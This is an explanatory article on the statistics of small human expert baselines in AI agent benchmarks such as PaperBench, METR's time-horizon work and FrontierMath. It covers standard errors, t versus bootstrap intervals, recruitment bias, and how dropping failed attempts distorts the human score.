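# Sampling error in small human baselines for comparing AI agents with research experts

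## Human baselines and the experts they stand for

A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Evaluators compare it with the scores of AI systems on the same tasks. Some of these systems are research agents, which are language models that plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results largely on their own. The baseline for a research agent usually comes from specialists, such as people with machine learning PhDs, engineers from AI companies, or mathematicians. Evaluators then report whether the agent matches, beats, or falls short of the experts.

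Specialists are expensive, and one attempt at a research task can take several days, so the human score on a task often comes from one to five people. Because people differ in skill, a different handful would have produced a different score. Sampling error is the difference between the score of the people tested and the score of the wider group they represent, and it arises because only some of that group took the test.

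### From a task to a human score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of recent machine learning papers from scratch. It uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agent receives a paper and some clarifications, and must write a program that regenerates the findings. It may browse the internet but not look at the authors' own code. The OpenAI team wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 small requirements, each of which a submission either meets or doesn't. A submission's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets, as judged by a second language model.

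Each agent made three complete attempts, or runs, at each paper. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. That score is long out of date, but the design is still typical.

Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were working towards one to serve as human "baseliners", after screening their CVs and giving them a technical test. They planned three attempts on each of four papers, where an attempt is one complete try by a baseliner, and assigned each baseliner to the papers that person felt most confident of replicating. Baseliners worked part-time and could use ChatGPT and similar assistants. After a week, only the baseliner with the best attempt on each paper continued, and that person's work provided the "expert" score. On the three papers where the best attempt ran to 48 hours, the human baseline was 41.4%, against 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1.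 Starace and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet outperform the human baseline.

So the 41.4% is based on three attempts, each the best of three, by at most three people. Judging whether it represents machine learning PhDs in general well takes a little statistics.

### Five terms and one example

Suppose nine baseliners attempt one task and score 30, 30, 40, 50, 50, 50, 60, 70 and 70 points out of 100. (The scores are invented, and so are the calculations that follow from them.)

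The mean is the ordinary average: the scores add up to 450, and 450 divided by nine is 50.

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the mean. The squared distances of each person's score from the mean of 50 add up to 1,800. Dividing that by one less than the number of people gives 225, and the square root of 225 gives a standard deviation of 15 points.

The standard error is the typical gap between the mean of a sample this size and the population's true mean. Nine other people from the same population would have produced a somewhat different mean. The standard error equals the standard deviation of individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people, which here is 15 divided by 3, or 5 points.

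A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. With large groups, the interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean. With nine people, it extends 2.3 standard errors, from about 38 to 62.

The bootstrap gives a similar range. A computer draws nine scores at random from the original nine, putting each back before the next draw so that scores can repeat, and takes their mean. One such redraw might be 30, 30, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 70, with a mean of 54.4. After several thousand redraws, the middle 95% of the means runs from about 41 to 59. This range is a little too narrow, as bootstrap ranges often are with small samples. The method captures only the uncertainty from whatever is redrawn. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), for example, redraw tasks and agent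 runs in *TasteVal* but keep the human experts fixed.

### What "beats experts" assumes

If an agent averages 60 over many runs of the same task, it has outscored the nine baseliners by ten points on average. This comparison has no error from sampling people, because it concerns only those nine and all of them took the test. It may have other errors, since the agent's runs vary and a marker can misjudge a submission.

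"The agent beats experts" is a different kind of claim, because most of the people it covers never sat the task. Getting there from the scores takes an argument, and the argument usually stays out of sight:

1. The agent outscored these people on these tasks.
2. These people resemble a random draw from a named expert population.
3. There are enough of them for their score to lie close to that population's score.
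4. So the agent outscores that expert population on these tasks.

The expert population is the wider group that a phrase like "beats experts" refers to, such as machine learning PhDs or working mathematicians. The first premise is a matter of record. The conclusion depends mainly on the other two, and in the invented example the third is already in doubt. The agent is ahead of the nine experts in the baseline, but it may not be ahead of the expert population, because the interval for the population's mean runs up to 62 and the average expert could therefore score 60 or 61.

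A fair objection is that many evaluators never wanted the conclusion. Some publish a human score only to show that people can do the task, which takes one success and doesn't require premises 2 and 3. Or a company might test all three of its engineers who write a certain kind of code and find that the agent outscores each of them. If the company only wants to know whether the agent outscored its own staff that week, it has tested the entire population and sampling error is zero. Sampling error becomes a problem when a reader applies the result to engineers outside the company.

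Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) make the same distinction for test questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the choice of people in a human baseline. An evaluator who also leaves the words "on these tasks" out of the conclusion is generalizing from a sample of tasks as well as a sample of people, and both add uncertainty.

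### Too few people, or the wrong people

Premises 2 and 3 can fail separately, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Sampling error comes from chance in who is selected, and it shrinks as more people take the test. With a standard deviation of 15, nine baseliners give a standard error of 5 and thirty-six give 2.5. Recruitment bias is a systematic difference between the people recruited and the expert population, and testing more recruits of the same kind doesn't reduce it. If the whole recruiting pool averages ten points below the profession, a thousand recruits will give a narrow confidence interval centered about ten points too low.

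A mathematics competition at MIT had both problems. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, around forty people, some of them exceptional undergraduates and some subject specialists, formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. Eight teams is a small number, which is the sampling problem. But the participants were also mostly members of Boston's mathematics community, most teams were about half undergraduates, and no team had a specialist in each of the four advanced fields on the paper. Epoch AI thinks the average team score is therefore probably a bit of an underestimate of what teams with all the requisite knowledge would manage. Another eight teams from the same pool would not repair that. (The organisers also tailored the advanced problems to the specialists who took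 part, which pushes the human score the other way.)

Whether the PaperBench baseliners' score of 41.4% is biased upward or downward depends on which population it is meant to represent. The baseliners had passed a technical test and mostly worked on papers that suited them, so they probably scored higher than machine learning PhDs assigned to papers at random would have. They may well have scored lower than the papers' own authors would have.

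The population a human baseline represents is easier to define for ordinary adults than for experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), calls for baselines from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An evaluator can compare that sample's demographics with census figures, but no comparable register exists for "experts in AI research". Even this framework leaves the choice of people out of its account of uncertainty. It lists three main sources: the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended ability, and randomness in the AI system.

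Where no register exists, evaluators can at least describe the people they found. In the human group for *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, 74.4% held a doctorate, 17.9% a master's degree and 7.7% a bachelor's. About half worked in biology, a third in chemistry and the rest in physics. A third were from the United States and 17.9% from Argentina. This is clearly not a random sample of the world's scientists, but a reader can see how it differs from one and guess whether the difference matters. That is harder with *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzle games whose human reference comes from successful plays by team members, though they had not seen the rule specification. Colleagues of a puzzle's designers probably solve it faster than strangers do, but readers cannot tell from these plays how much faster.

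Test conditions can change a human score even when the people stay the same. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 online participants questions about images under several viewing conditions and gave the same questions to 20 AI models. When participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the 20 models outscored them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only 6 models outscored them. The participants were the same in both conditions, so neither sampling error nor recruitment bias explains the difference. For research tasks, the corresponding conditions are hours, hardware and permitted tools. A description of the human population ought to include them, because "machine learning PhDs with two working days and a chatbot" is a different baseline from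 "machine learning PhDs".

### What "the human score" can mean

Even with the right participants, researchers have to reduce the scores to one number, and there is no standard way to do it. In the nine-person example, the mean and the median (the middle score) are both 50. The 80th percentile, the score that about four fifths of the people do not exceed, is around 64, and the best score is 70. The agent's score of 60 is above the mean and median but below the 80th percentile and the best score, and any of these comparisons could be reported as "AI versus human experts".

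The mean and the median are both meant to describe a typical member of a group, but that group may not include everyone tested. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games without instructions, an agent earns a high score by finishing levels in few actions. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organisers tested 486 members of the public, ten to a game, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. The baseline therefore leaves out players who got stuck. *Witness* likewise averages only successful plays. Leaving out unsuccessful players makes little difference on an easy level, but when only three players out of ten finish, the median comes from the top third of players.

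Until 14 April 2026, the same benchmark used the second-best human on each level as its baseline. It then switched to the median human, according to the changelog that *Workspace Optimization* (2026) examines. The second-best player needs no more actions than the median player and usually needs fewer, so the switch alone moves an agent that plays exactly as before closer to "human level", or past it. The organisers also raised the cap on scores and republished 15 games at the same time, so comparisons across that date mix the effects of all three changes.

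Using a high percentile of human scores can correct for careless participants. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recruited 517 people online for AutumnBench, a benchmark of 129 problems in small simulated worlds, and collected 20 attempts at each problem. The scores varied widely, often, they thought, because participants put in different amounts of effort. They therefore defined "human" performance on each problem as the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts, and described this as the performance of the average engaged human. The motive is reasonable, but the standard is more demanding than that description suggests. If a problem is scored simply right or wrong, five correct attempts out of 20 are enough to bring the 80th percentile to full marks, by the usual way of calculating percentiles. A problem can therefore count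 as one that "humans" solve even if three quarters of the participants who attempted it failed. (This is a calculation from the definition; Warrier and colleagues do not give it.) And because the percentile is calculated separately for each problem, there may be no single participant who performed at that level throughout.

PaperBench uses the best of three human attempts as its baseline, and TasteVal uses the best of at least two. Such a baseline depends on the number of participants as well as their skill, because a larger group tends to have a higher top score. Burnell and colleagues discuss the sample maximum as a possible bar for AI systems and note that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

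Joint results are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI scored the mathematics competition results in two ways, by the average team's share of problems solved and by the share that at least one of the eight teams solved. It then reweighted both scores because the competition had a larger proportion of the hardest problems than the full FrontierMath benchmark. The AI model was o4-mini-medium, which was the strongest on FrontierMath at the time.

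| Way of counting | On the 23 competition problems | Reweighted to the full benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| Solved by at least one team | about 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | about 22% | about 37% |

The same forty people thus produced four human baselines in one afternoon, from 19% to 52%. In both columns, the model beats the average team but loses to the teams' combined score. Epoch AI calls the definition of the baseline "somewhat ambiguous" and distrusts its own reweighting, with good reason, since o4-mini-medium scored 19% on the full benchmark, not 37%. It also notes that the combined score gives the humans several attempts at each problem, while the model had one. PaperBench has a mismatch in the same direction, because the human figure is the best of three attempts, while o1's results come from three runs counted together. *STREAM (ChemBio)*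 (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, includes a sensible rule that evaluators should briefly justify a human summary that is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's.

Some benchmarks use a published result as the human baseline. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents the starting point of an existing research paper and divides the agent's score by the score of the method that the paper introduced. A ratio above 1 means the agent beat that method, which the benchmark treats as a soft upper bound on human performance. The comparison is demanding and natural for research, but the denominator is a single result from one team. That result was also presumably published because it was good, so it is far from a random draw from human scores.

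A few "human scores" don't come from testing people, so they have no sampling error to calculate. In a chart of AI and human performance, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the human baseline at 100% for a benchmark of office work and for household tasks, on the grounds that designers built them from things people routinely do.

### When two people count as one

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so it matters whether two researchers who work on a problem together for a week and hand in one result count as a sample of one or two.

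When two researchers produce a single result between them, the baseline has a sample size of one for the purpose of sampling error. The sample size is the number of results that could have differed from one another, and a standard deviation cannbe calculated from just one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for example, the human baseline comes from two researchers who spent seven days tuning four existing methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports their best score, 0.23 on a scale where 1 is the ideal. The four methods do not count as four observations of human skill, because the same two people tuned all of them.

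Because the two researchers worked together for the week, the study has a single observation from the population of such pairs. A pair's result may well be better and steadier than a lone researcher's, since the two can catch each other's mistakes. Had they worked separately for the same week, the study would have two observations of individual researchers. Those results would likely be worse, but they would certainly be more informative about the spread among researchers.

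By the same reasoning, the forty or so mathematicians at MIT count as eight observations. Counting attempts can also overstate the sample size when one person attempts several tasks. PaperBench's plan called for twelve attempts from eight baseliners, so some people must have worked on more than one paper, and an unusually strong baseliner would then raise the human score on each paper they attempted. These twelve attempts provide less information about PhDs than attempts by twelve different people would.

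*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows a different failure of independence. Fifteen experts predicted which design had won in A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of a web page to different visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. They agreed with one another so strongly that, by the study's calculation, the fifteen amounted to about 1.8 independent judgments. That figure describes how much an evaluator gains by pooling the experts' answers to find out which design won, which is very little when everyone makes the same mistakes. It doesn't mean that the study in effect tested fewer than two people. Agreement helps in estimating how well such experts predict on these 50 tests, because similar people get similar scores and fifteen of them give a fairly precise average. The experts may agree because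 the whole profession thinks alike or because the study happened to recruit from one part of it, and telling which again depends on knowing how they were recruited.

### What published baselines report

A reader can run these checks only if the publication reports the necessary information, and many do not. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. In the plain-language summary, they wrote that most comparisons "aren't very trustworthy", partly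 because many studies test too few people or give the people and the AI tasks that are effectively different. Testing too few people means that premise 3 fails, while using different tasks undermines even premise 1, because an agent cannot outscore people on a task they did not do.

Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images, using a language model to find the relevant passages and people to verify every entry. Of these papers, 51.5% contain no human evaluation, and another 27.7% give a human score without the number of participants. That leaves about 21 papers that report both. More than half of the papers with a human evaluation therefore omit the number of participants, without which readers cannot estimate even a rough standard error.

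These are mostly tests of ordinary vision, for which participants are cheap to recruit. The share may be different for research tasks, where an evaluator who has gone to a lot of trouble to find three baseliners is more likely to mention it. Kang and colleagues also describe this only as a gap in documentation, since the original studies may have been sound even though readers have no way to tell.

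## How much performance varies between experts and between attempts

The nine invented baseliners had a standard deviation of 15 points, and everything that followed depended on that figure. An evaluator with only two or three attempts at a real research task cannot estimate the standard deviation with any confidence. Larger studies in which skilled people all do the same task give a rough idea of how much their performance varies, and a few also indicate how much of the difference between people would persist if they tried again.

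### What goes into one score

A common statistical model treats a person's score on a task as a sum of four parts:

score = task + person + person-by-task + residual

The task part is the average score the expert population would get on this task. The person part is how far someone's general skill is above or below the average expert's. The person-by-task part is how well that person's particular skills fit the task. For example, a skilled statistician may never have written GPU code. The residual is luck within the attempt, such as a first idea that happens to work or a bug that takes an afternoon to fix.

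Suppose the task average is 50, and a baseliner is 10 points better than the average expert, but is poorly suited to this task (minus 15) and gets lucky on this attempt (plus 5). They score 50. An expert with average skill, fit and luck also scores 50, so the evaluator cannot tell the two apart. Adding more baseliners improves the estimates of the task average and the total spread. But if each person makes only one attempt at one task, the evaluator cannot separate the effects of skill, fit and luck on any score.

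When the same people attempt several tasks, evaluators can start to see differences in general skill, because some people consistently do better. Separating luck from how well a person suits a particular task requires repeated attempts by that person at equivalent tasks, since someone repeating the identical task would remember the solution. Few evaluators will pay for this when one attempt takes a week.

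The between-expert spread is the standard deviation of true performance across experts on the same task, so it includes both skill and fit with the task. The within-expert spread is the standard deviation across one expert's repeated attempts at equivalent tasks. The squares of these two spreads add up to the square of the total spread. The invented baseliners' total spread of 15 points could therefore come from a between-expert spread of 12 and a within-expert spread of 9 (144 + 81 = 225), or the other way round. In the first case, someone who scored 70, 20 points above the mean, would be expected to keep 64% of that lead (144/225) and score about 63 on an equivalent task. In the second case, they would be expected to keep only 36% of it and score about 57.

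### The 28-to-1 programmer

Programming is similar to machine learning research, and researchers have timed programmers since the 1960s. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), Sackman, Erikson and Grant reported on twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience. Each wrote and debugged two programs, one that solved algebraic equations and one that found the way through a maze. They debugged one program at a live terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for every result. The experiment was designed to compare these two ways of working, but it became famous for the differences it found between programmers. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

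*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) shows that this ratio mixes people who worked at the terminal with people who had to wait for results. Within either group, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers also used low-level assembly language instead of the recommended language, JTS, and without them the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1. *Programmer variability* (Dickey, 1981) had already noted that only eight of the twelve knew JTS beforehand. So part of the gap that people attributed for decades to individual talent came from which language the programmers used and whether they already knew it.

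Even 9.5 to 1 is a poor measure of spread, because it depends on two extreme people and tends to grow with the size of the group. Prechelt prefers to divide the 75th percentile of the times by the 25th, which compares typical members of the slower and faster halves. Across 61 tasks and 614 people, this ratio was usually around 2, and the standard deviation was about half the mean. Most participants were computer science students. Many could save time by handing in worse work, so some of the differences between them don't show up in the times.

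Comparing quartiles instead of extremes also shrinks other large ratios. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports that people who wrote the same program in Java took from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17, but the 75th percentile was only 2.55 times the 25th.

### METR's baselines

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has timed people on the same tasks it gives to AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The people timed on the longer tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked on HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench, seven machine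 learning research problems of eight hours each. The paper reports 286 successes in 558 attempts on the two sets. Its appendix gives the same 286 successes in roughly 460 attempts on HCAST alone, so the success rate was either 51% or about 62%, depending on the count.

The successful baseliners still differed a good deal in speed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses the tasks that several people completed, and models each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length. On a scale of natural logarithms, the standard deviation is 0.78. It follows that when two baseliners both complete a task, the slower one typically takes about twice as long as the faster. (METR does not give this figure. The difference between two such logarithms has a standard deviation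 of 0.78 × √2 = 1.10, half of all differences exceed 0.67 × 1.10 = 0.74, and e to the power 0.74 is 2.1.)

In the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher wrote that tasks often have "0-2 baselines", or human completion times. Where nobody has completed a task, METR's staff estimate its length, and 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four. One professional's completion time is therefore only a little more informative than an educated guess.

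The table uses Prechelt's measure for these studies. He also cites a field study in which DeMarco and Lister gave one task to professionals in 35 organisations.

| People and task | 75th percentile of time divided by 25th |
|---|---|
| 12 experienced programmers debugging the algebra program, more varied group of six (Sackman and colleagues) | 3.3 |
| Programmers writing one program in Java (*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes*) | 2.55 |
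| 166 professionals, one task (DeMarco and Lister) | 1.9 |
| 614 people, mostly students, 61 tasks (Prechelt) | about 2 |
| Professionals who succeeded on METR's tasks (METR) | 2.9, calculated from the 0.78 above |

(For the last row, the quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations on either side of the middle, so the ratio is e to the power 2 × 0.674 × 0.78.)

A much larger gap appeared when Kwa and colleagues at METR timed two groups on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. In one case a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 93. There are only four such pairs, and two of the contractors' solutions did not earn full marks, so the exact range is unreliable. The contractors often didn't know the tools the repository used, so the gap mostly reflects how well each group's knowledge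 fit the task. The AI agents' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert who knows the context would need.

### Skill or luck

METR's model uses a single random factor to cover both differences between people and day-to-day variation in one person's speed. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* separates the two. He collected four data sets in which developers solved the same programming tasks, 21 in all, and had to reach acceptable quality before stopping. Productivity, defined as one divided by the hours spent, had a standard deviation that averaged 55% of the mean, and the faster half of developers were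 2.44 times as productive as the slower half. About 30% of the variance came from variation within the same developer.

Taken at face value, these averages imply a spread of about 46% of the mean between experts and about 30% between attempts by the same expert. (These spreads are calculated from Jørgensen's figures: 0.55 squared is 0.30, and the square roots of 70% and 30% of that are 0.46 and 0.30.) By this estimate, skill matters more than luck, but luck is too large to ignore. The split may well be different for research, where a wrong first idea can waste days.

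Others put more weight on variation within the person. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) notes that a small study by Curtis suggested that the same developer's bug-fixing times vary a lot from task to task. William Nichols, whom InApps quotes, studied 494 students who each wrote several programs. Of these, 482 beat the average time on at least one program and 415 were slower than average on at least one, so at least 403 (482 + 415 − 494) did both. This rules out a fixed ranking from fast to slow, but we can infer little from it about the size of the within-expert spread. Even a very good student will probably have one bad assignment in a series, and a poor fit with the task can cause it as easily as bad luck.

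Research leaves more room for disagreement than programming to a specification. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card (0.89 times) to almost three times the odds (2.93), and 20 of the 29 found a statistically significant effect. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and they reached opposing conclusions. Nobody knew the right answer in either study, so the spread in estimates doesn't measure differences in quality. But a benchmark that used one team's estimate as "the expert result" could have got a very different number by hiring another team.

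### Skewed scores and logarithms

Working times usually have a long tail on the slow side. Prechelt explains that they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. Jørgensen adds that many influences on productivity probably multiply. For example, a developer who writes code twice as fast as another and needs half as many rewrites has a fourfold advantage. When many independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. The times themselves are then "lognormal", with the long tail that both researchers observed.

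Research scores can also be skewed because often a few people spot the method that makes a problem easy while the others keep using a worse one. Prechelt suggests a similar explanation for one group of programmers whose times seemed to have two peaks.

Logarithms help when ratios matter more than differences. If three attempts last 2, 4 and 16 hours, their mean is 7.3 hours, which is longer than two of the three. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, 5.0 hours, which the slow attempt affects less. METR uses the geometric mean for its task lengths, and METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. Some RE-Bench tasks use a logarithm in the score, so cutting a program's running time from ten minutes to five earns the same credit as cutting it from two minutes to one.

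Taking logarithms doesn't fix every problem with the data, however. METR found that the lognormal curve fitted its times reasonably well, but Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who reanalysed the raw data, found that a tail of very slow attempts remained even on a log scale. Zero has no logarithm, so the method can't handle scores of zero, and it doesn't help with pass-or-fail results. On a percentage scale like PaperBench's, it also exaggerates differences between low scores, putting 1% and 2% as far apart as 40% and 80%.

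### What happens to the failures

METR bases its HCAST task lengths on the 286 successful attempts and excludes the failed ones. In a hypothetical example, ten experts would need 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 hours for a task, but the evaluator stops everyone after eight hours, so only six finish.

| | All ten, if they could continue | The six who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest and slowest | 2 and 30 hours | 2 and 8 hours |
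| Geometric mean | 7.4 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Standard deviation of the logarithms | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Dropping the failures makes the experts look faster and more alike than they are. The smaller standard deviation shrinks the standard error, so the evaluator is more confident in a less accurate estimate. METR's 0.78 may be biased in the same way, because it also comes from successful attempts only.

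Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that using only successful attempts makes the tasks look shorter and so underestimates the AI models. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. They left out failed attempts because many people seemed to fail from lack of expertise, boredom or interruptions, and because the payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving to an easier task. If someone quits after an hour because another task pays better, that hour is weak evidence of how hard the task is.

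*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with the baseliners' actual success rates, failures included, despite the baseliners' poor incentives. It argues that this probably reflects progress towards human-level agency better than METR's trends, which hold models to the same success rate however long the task. Counting the failures makes a large difference. The baseliners could spend up to eight hours on a task, but Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for them, using the same method as for the models. They think this figure is artificially low. The true figure probably lies between the results of counting every failure and counting none, and only better incentives for the baseliners would narrow that range.

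When people fail only because time runs out, an easy partial remedy is to take the median of all attempts, including the failures. In the invented example, the median of the ten times is 7 hours, halfway between the fifth and sixth fastest, and the evaluator can calculate it without knowing how long the four who ran out of time would have taken. This works as long as clearly more than half of the baseliners finish. Survival analysis, a family of methods from medical statistics, goes further and treats an eight-hour failure as evidence that the person needed more than eight hours. METR acknowledges in its note that this would increase its estimates of task length.

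### Does screening make experts alike?

This evidence concerns programmers in general, so it may overstate the variation among three baseliners who passed a hard test. Prechelt suspects that the Sackman programmers varied so much partly because programmers' training in the 1960s was so uneven. A group with similar training should vary less, and a hard test also keeps out people who cannot do the work at all.

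Screening applicants with a test narrows the spread in skill only to the extent that the test predicts performance on the real task. Suppose an evaluator hires the top fifth of applicants on a test whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with skill at the real work. If both follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of skill is only about 10% smaller among those hired than among all applicants. (These values are assumed. Taking the top fifth removes 78% of the variance in test results, and so 0.5² × 78%, or 20%, of the variance in skill, and the square root of 0.80 is about 0.90.) Even a perfect test would leave almost half of the original standard deviation. Screening doesn't reduce the variation due to luck within an attempt. It also doesn't reduce the variation due to how well each person suits the particular task, unless the evaluator also matches people to tasks.

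The available data mostly suggest that people selected for expertise still vary widely in performance. METR's baseliners were experienced professionals, most of them from leading universities, and METR tried to match them to suitable tasks. Their successful times still varied by the factor of three above, and Kwa and colleagues write that their skills "vary significantly". DeMarco and Lister's professionals differed about as much as Prechelt's students. In both many-analysts studies, the researchers' level of expertise explained little of the variation in their results. None of these studies compares the same people before and after a screen, and METR's pool spans three professions, so a narrower group such as PhDs in one subfield could vary less. An evaluator who expects a narrower group to vary less can check by giving everyone who passed the screen the same short task and measuring how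 much their results differ.

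## Uncertainty in an average of one to five experts

Since even screened experts differ this much, the average score of three of them depends a good deal on which three the evaluator hired. The standard error measures how much that average typically varies from one group of three to another.

Each expert's score is the population's mean plus a personal deviation. The standard deviation of these deviations, σ, measures the total spread from skill, fit and luck combined. If the experts are independent, the variances (squared standard deviations) of their deviations add up, so the sum of n scores has a variance of nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n². The average therefore has a variance of σ²/n and a standard error of σ/√n. In the invented population with a spread of 15 points, the standard error is 15 points for one expert, 10.6 for two, 8.7 for three and 6.7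 for five.

However, the evaluator doesn't know σ and normally uses instead s, the standard deviation of the observed scores. With three people, s is a very rough estimate of σ.

### When three scores must also supply the spread

Suppose three new people from the invented population score 40, 50 and 70. Their mean is 53.3 and s is 15.3, which happens to be close to the true 15. Three others might have scored 50, 50 and 60, with the same mean but an s of only 5.8. If scores follow a bell curve, s for three people is less than half the true spread 22% of the time. The evaluator can't tell from the scores when this has happened, because three experts may score alike by chance or because everyone in their profession performs alike.

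*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a 95% interval for an AI model's score of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works for the evaluations Miller had in mind, which have many questions. With only a few people, the multiplier must be larger to allow for the error in s. The t interval takes its multiplier from Student's t distribution, which depends on the "degrees of freedom", the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. For n scores there are n − 1. Two people provide only one, the gap between their scores, and the multiplier is 12.7. It falls to 4.3 for three people, 3.2 for four and 2.8 for five.

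| People | Where s falls in 95% of samples, as a multiple of σ | Half-width of the 95% t interval | Half-width using 1.96 | How often the 1.96 interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 to 2.2 | 9.0 s | 1.4 s | 70% |
| 3 | 0.16 to 1.9 | 2.5 s | 1.1 s | 81% |
| 4 | 0.27 to 1.8 | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 86% |
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.7 | 1.2 s | 0.9 s | 88% |

(These are calculations from the standard t and chi-squared distributions, and they assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

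For the scores 40, 50 and 70, the 95% interval calculated with 1.96 runs from 36 to 71, and the 95% t interval runs from 15 to 91. The t interval may be too wide to be useful, but it is wide because three scores contain very little information. The 1.96 interval understates this uncertainty. It is almost the same as the 80% t interval, which runs from 37 to 70, so an evaluator who wants a narrower range can report the t interval at 80% and label it as such.

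The t interval also needs scores that are roughly bell-shaped, so for working times it is better to calculate it on logarithms. For the earlier attempts of 2, 4 and 16 hours, with their geometric mean of 5.0 hours, the t interval runs from about 0.4 to 70 hours. (The logarithms have a mean of 1.62 and a standard deviation of 1.06, and 4.30 × 1.06/√3 = 2.63. Converting 1.62 ± 2.63 back to hours gives the range.)

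### Why the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap needs no formula and doesn't assume a normal distribution, but with only two or three experts it gives an interval that anyone could read directly from the scores.

If two people score 40 and 70, there are four equally likely redraws: 40 and 40, 40 and 70, 70 and 40, and 70 and 70. Their means are 40, 55, 55 and 70. A 95% percentile interval cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the means. Since a quarter of the means are 40 and a quarter are 70, the cuts remove neither value, and the interval is 40 to 70.

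With three people there are 27 equally likely redraws. Only one of them has the lowest score all three times, but that is 3.7% of the redraws, still more than 2.5%. The interval for scores of 40, 50 and 70 is therefore again their full range, 40 to 70.

If the population is symmetric, each person has an even chance of scoring above or below the true mean, and such a range misses the mean only when everyone scores on the same side of it. This happens half the time with two people and a quarter of the time with three. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true mean 50% of the time with two people and 75% with three, less often than the 1.96 interval does.

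Wang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, prove that for bell-shaped scores the coverage of the percentile bootstrap interval cannot exceed 1 − 2^−(n−1), whatever confidence level the evaluator chooses. For five people the limit is 93.75%, so this method cannot produce a true 95% interval. In their simulations, coverage was even lower, about 84% with 5,000 redraws. The average bootstrap interval for five people was 1.45σ wide, against 2.33σ for the t interval. Evaluators who choose the bootstrap for its narrower intervals will therefore miss the true mean more often.

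Skew makes the range of a small sample less likely to contain the mean. In METR's lognormal model of working times, about 65% of people finish faster than the mean time. The range of three such times contains the mean only 68% of the time (1 − 0.65³ − 0.35³, calculated from METR's standard deviation of 0.78).

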